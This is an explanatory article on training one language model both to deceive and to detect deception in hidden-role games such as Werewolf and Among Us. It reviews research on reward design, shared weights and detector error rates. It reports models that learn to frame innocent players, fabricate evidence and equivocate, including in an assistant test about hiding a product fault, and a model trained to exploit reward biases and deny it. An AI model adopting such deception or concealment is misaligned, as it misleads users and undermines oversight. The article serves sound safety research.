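# Training one model as both deceiver and deception detector

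## What it means to train one model in both roles

Training one language model as both deceiver and deception detector means rewarding the same model, at different times, for making others believe something false and for noticing when someone else does it. Instructions at the start of the conversation assign the model its role. Much of this work uses hidden-role games, often the party game Werewolf, in which a few players conceal their team and the majority must find them.

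### One round of Werewolf

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-player version of Werewolf. The two werewolves know each other's identity, while the four villagers (a Seer, a Witch and two plain villagers) know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill, and the Seer learns whether one player of their choice is a werewolf. The Witch has one potion that saves the victim and another that poisons a player, and can use each once. Each day every living player speaks once, then everyone votes, and the player with the most votes dies. The villagers win when no werewolves remain, and the werewolves win when they equal or outnumber the villagers.

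Suppose Players 2 and 5 are the werewolves, and they kill Player 3 on the first night. Five players remain. Player 2 speaks early and says, "I am the Seer. I inspected Player 4 last night, and Player 4 is a werewolf." Player 4 is the real Seer and says so. Player 6, a plain villager, has no private information and must choose between two players who both claim to be the Seer. Player 6 says, "Player 2 went straight for an execution before anyone was under suspicion. I vote for Player 2." If the table executes Player 4, two werewolves face two villagers and the werewolves win. If it executes Player 2, one werewolf faces three opponents.

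In this invented example, one model wrote all of these speeches. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes similar speeches from a real trained model. In one, the model plays a werewolf and claims to be the last surviving Seer. In another, it plays a villager and dismisses a werewolf's speech as vague, rushed and full of invented details.

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that afterwards determine what text the model produces. Players 2 and 6 run on the same weights. They differ in their role prompt, the system prompt that tells the model which part to play. In slightly simplified notation, Jiang and colleagues write each speech as

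*y* = *f*(*c*, *p*; *θ*)

where *c* is the conversation so far, *p* is the player's role information and *θ* stands for the weights. Everyone at the table shares *c* and *θ*. The whole difference between the false claim and the accusation therefore has to come from *p*, which covers the role and whatever the player learned in private.

The model is trained by reinforcement learning. It acts, receives a score, and an update to its weights makes text that led to a good score more likely next time. The rules of Werewolf determine the score, so nobody has to judge the speeches. Jiang and colleagues give each player a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and cut the reward of players who went out early to 75 per cent of its value. Training therefore reinforces Player 6's accusation if the villagers win and Player 2's lie if the werewolves win. In self-play, copies of one model play against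 each other and the same weights learn from both sides. One drawback, which Jiang and colleagues point out, is that one team always wins, so some of the play earns a reward even when both sides played badly.

Player 2 is in the deceiver role, where the model earns reward for making others believe something false. Player 6 is in the detector role, where it earns reward for identifying a deceiver or a deceptive statement. These labels describe what the model is rewarded for, so they do not guarantee that any given sentence is false or honest. A werewolf may tell the truth for a whole day to gain trust, and a villager may bluff to protect the Seer.

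*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a platform that pits existing models against each other, argues that mastering Werewolf requires both deceiving and detecting deception. Safety researchers can therefore use the game to test how well a model manipulates and how well it resists manipulation, with nothing real at stake.

### What counts as deception

In these games, deception means causing a false belief because that belief serves the speaker's goal. For a model in training, the goal is whatever earns reward in its role.

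Published definitions of deception differ mainly in how much they assume about the model's mind. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, require only that a system systematically cause false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the false belief is its goal. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also titled *AI Deception*, turn this into conditions that an observer can check. A speaker sends a signal, and a listener forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the speaker, the action is reasonable given the belief, and the belief differs from what the speaker believes.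 Player 2's claim meets all three conditions, because a villager who believes it will sensibly vote against Player 4, that vote helps the werewolves, and Player 2 knows that Player 4 is not a werewolf.

A definition of this kind suits games, because the game engine records every role and every vote, but it doesn't distinguish a planned lie from a trained habit. Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have a view about what its owner believes, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Habit may likewise be the better explanation when a model claims to be the Seer on the first day of every game, whatever the other players have said.

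Three neighbouring cases need separating from deception.

Error is the simplest case. Suppose Player 1 believes Player 2's false claim that Player 4 is a werewolf and repeats it. This may mislead others, but Player 1 gains nothing from their mistake. Hallucination, in which a model produces unfounded content, also belongs here. Chen and colleagues exclude it from deception because the model doesn't benefit from what the listener then does.

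A false statement that everyone recognises as play is also different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) notes that, on the traditional definition, a joke, a novel or an actor's line is a lie only if the speaker means the audience to believe it. Similarly, someone who asks a model for a villain's monologue is not led to believe anything false. Werewolf players have agreed to a game of lying and know that somebody will lie, but the villagers do not know which statement is the lie, and Player 2 gains only if they believe it. Smith and colleagues regard it as unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character has any deceptive intent. The functional definition counts Player 2's claim as deception without settling that question.

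A person can mislead by omission without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. She has not lied, though she has tried to deceive. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), a study of models playing the hidden-role game of that name, therefore defines lying and deception separately and lets true statements count as deception. Mary's answer also differs from plain silence, because it leaves her boyfriend with a wrong belief, whereas a Seer who keeps quiet to survive the night only leaves the others uninformed. Checking each sentence against the record will catch Player 2 but miss Mary, because what she said was true.

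### How to score a detector

A detector's miss rate is the share of deceptive cases it passes as honest, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases it flags as deceptive. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Detector flags it | Detector clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive statements | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Honest statements | 8 | 152 | 160 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent, and the false-alarm rate is 8 out of 160, or 5 per cent. The two rates need to be read together, because a detector that cleared all 200 statements would have a false-alarm rate of zero and be right 80 per cent of the time while missing every lie. Honest statements usually outnumber deceptive ones, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms relative to correct flags. Here, 8 of the 38 flags, about one in five, fall on honest speakers.

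*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a Llama model that earlier training had taught to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. When asked to review its own answers, the model reported no exploitation, so its false-alarm rate was zero and its miss rate was 100 per cent. After the researchers trained a reviewing role into it, their best version missed 3.4 per cent of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent of the clean ones.

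### Four ways to arrange the two roles

The deceiver and detector can share different amounts of a model, and results from one arrangement do not necessarily apply to another.

The deceiver and detector have the most in common when the same weights serve both roles and only the role prompt changes, as in the Werewolf round. Jiang and colleagues train this way, and He and colleagues compare it with other conditions. An update that improves the werewolf's lie also changes the weights the villager will use to judge the next lie.

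A developer can partly separate the two roles with an adapter, a small set of added parameters that can be on for one role and off for the other. In the system that Dietz and colleagues built, the main model answers with the adapter off. The adapter then comes on, and an added instruction prompts the model to write a review that ends in a pass or a fail. The software removes the review before the conversation continues. Training the reviewer therefore cannot change how the main model answers. The main model still affects the reviewer, which consists of the main model plus the adapter and inherits any blind spot that the adapter does not correct. The reviewer learned from examples that a separate, stronger model had labelled, not by competing with the main model.

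Two models can also start from the same weights and then train separately, so that an update to one doesn't change the other. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an agent and a detector (which they call a monitor) the same base model but separate parameters and rewards. A fixed verifier checks the detector's accusation against the record. If the record supports the accusation, the detector receives a reward and the agent a penalty. In one variant, the detector is a smaller model from an older generation of the same family, which brings the pair closer to having no weights in common.

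Finally, the deceiver and detector can be unrelated models. In their main experiment, He and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, play one seat and Google's much larger Gemma-3-27B play the opposing team. The two models have separate weights, but they are not entirely unrelated, because before the reinforcement learning began, Qwen had learned by imitating winning turns from three stronger models, including Gemma. Qwen also still learns to play on both the hidden side and the majority side, but it never plays against itself. An experiment can therefore train one set of weights in both roles without the detector ever having to catch a deceiver that runs on those same weights.

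### Three separate questions

Rewarding a model for lying as a werewolf may make it better at misleading only under the werewolf prompt, only in Werewolf, or only against the opponents it trained with. Or the model may acquire a general deceptive skill that also appears under other prompts, outside the game, or against new opponents.

A model trained in both roles may make related errors in each. Whatever made Player 2's claim sound like a Seer's when the model wrote it may also make it sound like a Seer's when the model reads it. Miss rates cannot reveal this, because they measure how many deceptive statements a detector misses, not which ones. Suppose a second detector also misses 10 of the 40 deceptive statements in the table. If the two detectors' misses were unrelated, they would have two or three in common on average (40 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 2.5). If both miss the same ten, the second detector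 catches nothing that the first missed.

A detector can be independent of the deceiver in several ways, and having few errors in common is at most one of them. If the two share weights, a developer who relies on the detector is depending on a single training run for both, and tampering with those weights affects both.

Lying well and catching liars appear to be at least partly separate skills in a model. As of April 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had tested 18 models over 2,054 games of *Among Us*, rating each one separately as impostor and as crewmate. Reasoning models were much better impostors than the others but about equally good as crewmates. The crewmate rating is a rough measure of detection, since crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, but a single underlying skill would not easily explain the difference between the roles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, using newer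 models and about 31,000 games of Werewolf, also found that models' strengths varied by role. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, lowered its team's chances of winning when it played the Seer.

The three questions can likewise have different answers. The model could show deceptive skill only under the werewolf prompt, while the detector, on the same weights, still falls for the werewolf's best lies. The reverse is also possible. Dietz and colleagues studied a Llama model with concealment trained into its weights, and a reviewer built on those weights caught nearly all of the concealment. Using separate weights would not guarantee different mistakes, since two unrelated detectors that learned from similar text may fall for the same trick.

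## How one set of weights learns both roles

Jiang and colleagues call their self-play method OMAR, short for "One Model, All Roles".

### One training step

In the round where Players 2 and 5 are werewolves and Player 3 died in the night, five players remain, so the software sends the model five prompts. Each contains the same conversation so far and a different role prompt. The model writes all five speeches at once, so nobody hears Player 2's claim to be the Seer until the next turn, when the software adds the speeches to the conversation and sends new prompts. Jiang and colleagues call this simultaneous speaking a computational approximation. Each time a player dies, the software sends one fewer prompt, and play continues until one team wins.

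Each player's reward of 1 or 0 then has to guide the update for every token (a word or piece of a word) the player produced over several days of talk. The training algorithm, PPO, also uses a value estimate, which predicts at each point in the game how much reward the player will end up with. The advantage of a speech is roughly the reward minus that prediction. If the value estimate was 0.6 when Player 2 claimed to be the Seer, the claim has an advantage of about 0.4 if the werewolves win and −0.6 if they lose.

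Ordinary PPO treats the whole game as one long text, and the advantages become noisier as the game gets longer. OMAR calculates them in two stages. It first treats each speech as a single move and carries the final reward back from the last speech to the first, giving each speech its own advantage. It then uses that advantage as a stand-in reward at the end of the speech and applies the same calculation to spread it over the speech's tokens. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely under the prompt that produced them, and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

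Jiang and colleagues report that training failed easily with the win-loss reward alone. They therefore had the model imitate games by expert human players first, and they stopped training early when it became unstable. They also used GPT-5 to check whether each speech sounded natural, showed some reasoning, kept to the format and avoided faults such as repeating the instructions. A speech that failed earned nothing, even in a won game. None of these checks tests whether a speech is true, so they do not penalize a fluent lie.

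### What OMAR's results show about each role

With the trained model, a version of Qwen3-4B, the werewolf team's win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also compared how often certain behaviours appeared among players who survived to the end and among those eliminated earlier.

| Behaviour | Surviving players | Eliminated players |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf conceals identity | 59% | 35% |
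| Werewolf manipulates the vote | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolf supports a teammate | 41% | 32% |
| Villager protects a player with special powers | 32% | 14% |
| Villager recognises deception | 51% | 34% |

These figures compare players with one another, not the model before and after training. They fit the idea that concealment and detection help a player survive, but survivors also speak later in the game, when everyone has more evidence.

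Jiang and colleagues give no win rate for the villagers, and one can't be inferred from the werewolves' 72 per cent without knowing whom the werewolves played against. The Werewolf experiment reused the evaluation set-up of an earlier experiment, in which the trained model played against its untrained base model. If it did so here too, the 72 per cent is the win rate of trained werewolves against untrained villagers, and it does not measure how well the trained villagers played. If the trained model played both sides, the villagers' share of wins fell from about 45 to 28 per cent, and the deceiver role gained more than the detector role. The rise in werewolf wins is therefore evidence only about the deceiver role.

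Training each side alone against a fixed opponent gives a cleaner comparison. *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a system for training several models at once, does this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 235-billion-parameter opponent. With a win-loss reward, the werewolves' win rate rose from 40.9 to 64.7 per cent, and that of the whole village team, trained in a separate run, rose from 23.9 to 41.6 per cent. Before training, werewolves who were voted out tended to confess, but afterwards they kept up the pretence to protect their teammates. Win-loss reward can thus improve either side, though a village win also depends on how well the Witch and the other special roles use their powers.

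### Two gradients in one update

A gradient lists, for every weight, which way and how strongly to change it. When both roles share weights, the update is the sum of two gradients:

*g* = *u* + *v*

*u* = E[ Σ *A* · ∇ log π(*y* | *c*, deceiver prompt; *θ*) ], summed over the deceivers' speeches

*v* = E[ Σ *A* · ∇ log π(*y* | *c*, detector prompt; *θ*) ], summed over the detectors' speeches

Here π is the probability that the model with weights *θ* gives to speech *y* after conversation *c*, and *A* is the advantage of that speech. The term ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the speech more likely, and E is the average over many games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) writes the update this way for two-player games in which one model plays both sides. PPO also limits the size of each step, but the sum has the same structure.

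Although the two roles have opposite rewards, *u* and *v* need not cancel, because they apply to different speeches under different prompts. When the werewolves win, *u* makes Player 2's false claim more likely under the werewolf prompt, while *v* makes Player 6's failed accusation less likely under the villager prompt. Each gradient is computed as if the other side were a fixed opponent, even though the same weights produce both sides' speeches.

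The effect of each role's training on the other depends on the dot product of their gradients, *u* · *v*. After a small step of size *η*, the deceiver's expected reward against an unchanged detector rises by about *η*(*u* · *u* + *u* · *v*), and the detector's reward against an unchanged deceiver rises by about *η*(*v* · *v* + *u* · *v*). Practice in one role therefore also improves the other when the dot product is positive, and undoes some of the other's learning when it is negative. If it is negative enough, one role gets worse overall. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) applies the same test to models that learn several tasks, counting two tasks as in conflict when the angle between their gradients exceeds 90 degrees.

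Training in both roles may reinforce the skill of remembering who claimed what, because a werewolf needs it to keep a story consistent and a villager needs it to notice when a story changes. The roles could conflict over going along with the last confident speaker, which helps a werewolf blend in but leads a villager into bad votes. The model can resolve this conflict by learning to go along only when the prompt assigns it the werewolf role.

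Papers on other tasks reach different conclusions about how common conflict is. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning produces much less interference between tasks than training on an expert's examples does, because the model learns from its own outputs, which keeps the corrections small and the gradients of different tasks nearly perpendicular. But *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured persistent conflict in a model learning to explore an environment and manipulate things in it. The model's conflict score settled at about 0.45, where 0 means no conflict, and using separate parameters for each phase of the task brought it close to zero.

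*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) computes how much each role contributes to a shared model's gradient after subtracting what the other roles cancel. A similar measurement could be made for Werewolf, but Jiang and colleagues report only behaviour and win rates, so their results do not show whether the deceiver and detector roles helped each other.

Unequal chances of winning cause a further problem. If werewolves win 70 per cent of games, a werewolf's win is only weak evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average reward for each role in each game and subtract it from the reward the model receives. With rewards of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a werewolf's win would count as +0.3 and a villager's as +0.7. When they left this correction out, the model's reasoning before its moves shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

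### A toy model of shared skill

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from a real system. Let deceptive skill be *d* = *s* + *a* and detection skill be *l* = *s* + *b*. The shared part *s* helps in both roles, *a* helps only the deceiver, and *b* helps only the detector. The deceiver wins with probability σ(*d* − *l*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). It wins 50 per cent of the time when the two skills are equal, and 88 per cent of the time when its skill is 2 higher than the detector's.

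The shared part cancels in self-play because *d* − *l* = *a* − *b*. The table compares self-play with matches against outsiders whose skill is 0.

| *s* | *a* | *b* | Deceiver's win rate in self-play | Deceiver's win rate against an outside detector | Detector's win rate against an outside deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 88% | 88% |
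| 0 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 50% |

When *s* increases from 0 to 2, the self-play win rate stays at 50 per cent, but success against the outside detector rises from 50 to 88 per cent. A developer who tracked only the self-play win rate could miss this large gain in general deceptive skill.

The shared part *s* grows because both roles' gradients increase it. A higher *s* helps each role against the other, but these gains cancel, so the self-play score doesn't change. At the start, the deceiver's gradient for (*s*, *a*, *b*) is (0.25, 0.25, 0) and the detector's is (0.25, 0, 0.25). Their sum is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so *s* grows twice as fast as either separate part.

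The second and third rows have identical win rates throughout, although one model has only shared skill and the other only separate skills. Testing against outside opponents can show that a model has improved in both roles, but not whether the roles draw on the same skill. To find that out, a researcher could train one role alone and test the other. In the toy model, training only the deceiver improves detection if *s* grows and leaves it unchanged if only *a* grows.

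Self-play scores can also stay nearly flat in real training. Liu and colleagues had their model play against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. It won 52.3 per cent of games at step 16, 51.7 per cent at step 128 and 50.9 per cent at step 384. Against an outside model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, the base model won an average of 18.7 per cent across six games, while a model trained by self-play on three of those games won 59.5 per cent.

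Those games included a simple form of poker, which rewards bluffing, but no game of hidden teams. Much of the gain may also be basic competence, since the instruction-tuned version averaged 57.6 per cent without self-play. On Truth and Deception, a game left out of training, the base model scored 49.6 per cent, compared with 75.5 for the instruction-tuned version and 84.0 after self-play. These results support the warning about self-play scores more than they support any claim about deceptive skill.

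### Paying for the right name

A win-loss reward trains detection only indirectly. In Werewolf, a villager may correctly name a werewolf and lose because the others vote differently, or vote for the wrong player and win anyway. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) added a direct reward for naming the hidden player.

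The game is a simplified *Among Us* in which four crewmates and one imposter move between rooms. The crewmates try to finish tasks while the imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice, then everyone votes. Before the discussion and after every message, the software prompts each living crewmate to say whom they would vote for and records the probability they assign to the true imposter. These answers are used only for training and do not affect the game.

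The "listening" part of the training penalises a crewmate by −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the crewmate gives to the true imposter. A probability of 0.25 incurs a penalty of 1.39, and 0.8 incurs 0.22. The "speaking" part rewards a message by how much it raises the crewmates' combined probability on the true imposter. If three crewmates move from 0.25 each to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the speaker earns 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45. Sarkar and colleagues reverse the sign for the imposter, who therefore earns reward by making the crewmates less sure of the truth, which is close to rewarding deception directly.

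With both additions, crewmates won about twice as often as crewmates trained on the game's own rewards for winning and finishing tasks. Most of the improvement came from listening rather than from the speaking reward. Training on the game's rewards alone can make a model worse at detecting imposters. Sarkar and colleagues trained one model this way after it had already learned to identify imposters, and it soon lost the ability and voted for everyone with equal probability.

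Crewmates and imposters then trained in alternating rounds against each other's earlier versions, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent. The two sides were separate models in these rounds, so the experiment tests the choice of reward, not the effect of shared weights.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues later found a similar contrast in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026). They placed one learning model among fixed ones, rotated its role and rewarded only wins. In Werewolf, its average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. When they instead showed Qwen2.5-7B game transcripts and rewarded it for naming the werewolves, its accuracy rose from about 0.46 to 0.65. Accuracy also rose in all four repeat runs, by 15 to 36 percentage points.

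Win-loss reward did work for one role, the Assassin in the game Avalon, who can rescue a lost game by correctly naming one hidden opponent, so winning and identifying are nearly the same task. The trained model gave short, agreeable replies during the game and saved its effort for the final guess. This helps reconcile Zhang and colleagues' unstable Werewolf runs with the gains in *AgentJet* and OMAR. A win-loss reward can teach a role, but whether it teaches detection depends on how closely winning is tied to detecting.

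A direct reward does not make the detector honest either. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, crewmates often made up evidence to persuade the others to eject the true imposter. The speaking reward is given for moving other players towards the right name, whether or not the supporting claims are true. With shared weights, learning to fabricate evidence as the detector could also make the model better at fabricating it as the deceiver.

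### Cues to the role and cues to the lie

Both kinds of reward depend on who is a werewolf, not on who has lied. A villager who votes for a werewolf helps the village even if that werewolf has told the truth, but voting for the Witch hurts the village even if the villager has correctly spotted that the Witch is posing as a plain villager. The reward therefore reinforces the use of any cue that separates werewolves from villagers, even one unrelated to lying.

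Sarkar and colleagues found that when all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to say nothing during the discussion. Only the imposter spoke, so everyone voted out the speaker. In other runs, the crewmates waited in the starting room and voted out whoever left it. These conventions won almost every game in the first round of training, but they required no judgement about whether a statement was true, and an imposter who knew the convention could defeat it by keeping quiet or staying in the room. The researchers kept one crewmate's behaviour fixed so that the team could not rely on such conventions.

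Shared weights may create a subtler cue. According to *AgentJet*, werewolves that run on one set of weights tend to talk and vote alike, which experienced villagers can use to find the team. Three werewolves with separately trained weights won 66.5 per cent of games, compared with 64.7 per cent for three that shared weights. The difference is too small to establish this explanation, but it is plausible. If so, villagers trained in self-play could learn to look for players who sound alike, which would be of little use against a single liar.

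Smith and colleagues warn that deception detectors in general may score well by recognising role-play, because many test sets obtain their deceptive examples by telling a model to play a deceptive character. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, surrounded by descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and unwavering gaze. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. A detector could match that label by detecting the theatrical prose, and then miss a plainly worded lie.

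A role prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, and found it very hard to get the model to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case saying "I am Qwen" was not a lie. This is less of a problem in Werewolf, because the prompt states the werewolf's true role, which its false claim contradicts. Success in the game still does not show whether a detector would recognise deception that no prompt had assigned.

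Zhang and colleagues trained a village team with rewards for identifying roles and moving votes, then had it play 100 games against each of nine other models, which played the werewolves. It won between 72 and 96 per cent of games against each opponent, so it had not just memorised one opponent's habits. In a separate experiment, its ability to identify werewolves improved most on later days, when there were more claims, votes and deaths to compare. But every opponent still played a werewolf in the same game, and voting patterns can reveal a werewolf who has told no lies. A test of lie detection would need to score truthful werewolves and bluffing villagers separately, because judging whether these players are lying by their role gives the wrong answer.

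## What training on hidden-role games changes

He and colleagues tested their trained models in games left out of training, against a new opponent, and in conversations unrelated to games. Training on the majority side transferred more broadly than training on the hidden side.

### Three games for training and three for testing

All six games come from *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 games for comparing models' social skills. In each of the six, a majority tries to find one or two hidden players.

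| Game | Use | The hidden side's task |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | Training | Pass as villagers and outlast them |
| Undercover | Training | Describe a slightly different secret word without standing out |
| Insider | Training | Know the secret word while the others guess it, then escape the vote |
| Spyfall | Held out | Answer questions about a location that only the others know |
| Resistance | Held out | Join missions and secretly make them fail |
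| Chameleon | Held out | Give a clue to a word that only the others know |

He and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 and studied the 4-billion-parameter version most closely. The model first learned to imitate turns from 292 games that stronger models had won. During reinforcement learning, it played one seat against Gemma-3-27B, with frozen copies of the imitation-trained model as teammates. For each update, the model played 36 starting positions eight times each. Training compared each result with the average for that position, so a win counted for little where the model usually won. The reward depended on winning and giving valid answers, not on telling the truth.

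In the training games, the model's win rate against Gemma rose from 33 per cent to 57 after imitation and 81 after 180 updates of reinforcement learning. In the held-out games, imitation made almost no difference (39 to 40 per cent), but reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 54. The 54 per cent is at the high end of the method's results. A second run of the same recipe reached 51 per cent after 60 updates and then fell back to 38, and ten runs of a recipe that used less compute ended at 46 on average.

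These gains are steadier than those Zhang and colleagues obtained when they rewarded only wins. The imitation stage is a likely reason, since they don't describe using one.

He and colleagues do not say how they divided the model's single seat between the two sides. The model very probably played both, because the sides developed different habits. After 120 updates, majority players often repeated their teammates' speeches, while hidden players copied their opponents in 45 per cent of speeches, up from 2 per cent. Practice on the majority side alone would probably not teach a model to blend in with the other team.

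### Results for each side

In the tests, the trained model filled every seat on its team. The table shows its percentage win rate across all six games. Qwen3.8-27B was not used in the training.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
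| Hidden, against Gemma | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 63.9 |
| Hidden, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

Over 180 updates, the majority side's win rate rose about 16 points against both opponents. The hidden side's rose 22 points against Gemma but did not improve against Qwen3.8-27B. Each figure rests on 360 games, so the hidden side could have made a real gain of up to about seven points against Qwen3.8-27B without it being detected, but not a gain of 22. He et al. conclude that the learned deception adapts to the training opponent. Imitating stronger players had earlier raised the hidden side's win rate against Qwen3.8-27B by 11 points, so the model did learn something about playing hidden roles that worked against an unfamiliar opponent, but it learned this through imitation.

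This result comes from one training run and one unfamiliar opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, which is from the same Qwen family as the trained model. It may be unusually good at detecting deception by a related model. Tests against several unrelated opponents, with separate results for each side, would show whether the trained deceiver fools only Gemma.

Some of the hidden side's improvement also comes from better use of the rules and has little to do with misleading anyone. After 180 updates, Resistance spies sabotaged 98 per cent of their missions, compared with 64 per cent after imitation. Caught Chameleons, who can still win by guessing the secret word, guessed it 92 per cent of the time, up from 78.

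The majority side's improvement likewise mixes detection with coordination. The share of its votes cast for a hidden player rose from 63 to 82 per cent in the training games and from 47 to 64 per cent in the held-out ones. In one Werewolf game, the Seer said it felt suspicious that two players were pushing for Shirley to be targeted. The other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf, but only the Seer had shown any judgement about who was lying.

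Voting together is still a powerful tactic. All the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15, and they won 36 of those 37. The held-out games are better evidence of detection because none of them has a Seer who can inspect another player. Players in those games can still copy a teammate's good guess, so the rise in correct votes overstates how much each player's judgement improved.

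Longer training hurt the hidden side most. Between updates 180 and 240, the win rate rose from 81 to 86 per cent in the training games but fell from 54 to 45 per cent in the held-out games. Out of 60 games, wins fell from 52 to 27 for Resistance spies and from 58 to 40 for Chameleons. One Chameleon, after being caught, said it needed to eat some cheese and then guessed its own clue as the secret word.

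### One seat, one team or both teams

He and colleagues also compared three ways of assigning the model to seats during reinforcement learning. In single-seat training, it played with frozen teammates against Gemma. In whole-team training, it filled every seat on one team and played against Gemma. In self-play, it filled every seat on both teams, as in OMAR.

All three methods brought the win rate in the training games to about 68 per cent within 60 updates, even though the self-play model had never encountered Gemma. Whole-team training later reached 80 per cent in those games, close to the single-seat result, but stayed near 47 per cent in the held-out games. Self-play reached 42.8 per cent in the held-out games after 40 updates and collapsed near update 90. The model's outputs ran to the length limit, and restarting the run did not help.

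The collapse is good evidence that self-play was less stable, since none of the 12 single-seat runs failed this way. The evidence that self-play generalises worse is weaker, because the self-play model scored 42.8 per cent after only 40 updates, while the main single-seat run scored 54.4 per cent after 180. The ten smaller single-seat runs averaged 43.0 per cent after 60 updates, with half as many games per update, so the self-play model did about as well as an ordinary single-seat model would have at a similar stage.

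The collapse also doesn't show that one set of weights cannot hold both roles, since the single-seat model almost certainly learned both and remained stable. However, that model's opponent stayed fixed, while a self-play model's opponent changes with every update. He and colleagues do not report results separately for each side after self-play, so their study can't show whether a detector that practised on its own lies became better or worse at catching another model's.

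### From false facts to false suspicions

To see how the hidden players deceived, He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label every speech. They gave it each player's role and private information but did not tell it how much training the speaker had received. The table shows the percentage of the hidden side's speeches with each label.

| Label | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
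|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses a player it knows to be innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| States a game fact it knows to be false | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Tells a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

Reinforcement learning moved the model from claims that other players could check to accusations that they could not, since these accusations may also get an innocent player killed but are less risky to make. The real Seer may contradict a werewolf who claims to have inspected Player 4, but nothing in the game record can refute a werewolf who calls Player 4's eagerness suspicious.

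This makes deception harder to detect, as Mary's true but misleading answer did. Checking each sentence against the record would catch fewer of the trained model's deceptions than the untrained model's, even though the trained model framed innocent players about twice as often. To catch the framing, a detector has to work out that the speaker knows the accused player is innocent.

The researchers checked 40 labels by hand and agreed with all 16 that concerned framing or white lies. The falsehood figures exclude Undercover, where hidden players routinely describe the other side's word as their own. The whole pattern comes from the main training run, and He and colleagues do not report these deception labels for the ten cheaper runs. Those runs did reproduce the shifts that software could count, such as votes and copied speeches.

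Models may favor equivocation even without training on games. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deception in a three-dimensional version of Among Us, cites work by Milkowski and Weninger in which models playing the text version mostly equivocated and seldom lied outright. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency.

### The same shift outside the games

He and colleagues then ran the model through 290 conversations from AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from the person it is talking to. In one, the assistant knows that a product has a faulty zipper. The untrained model said it was confident there were no known issues, while the imitation-trained model was more likely to mention the fault. GPT-6-Luna played the human and judged the answers. The figures are percentages of conversations.

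| Answer | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 23.9 |
| Partial lie (conceals or equivocates) | 22.4 | 27.2 | 39.1 | 45.3 |
| Outright falsification | 62.1 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 30.8 |

The amount of deception outside the games stayed about the same, but its form changed in the same direction as in the games. The two kinds of lie together made up 74 per cent of conversations after imitation, 79 per cent after 180 updates and 76 per cent after 240, and the changes in truthful answers are within what chance could produce. Between imitation and update 240, outright falsification fell by a third while partial lies rose by two-thirds. This suggests that rewarding deception in games affected more than the model's play, but did not simply make it more deceptive everywhere.

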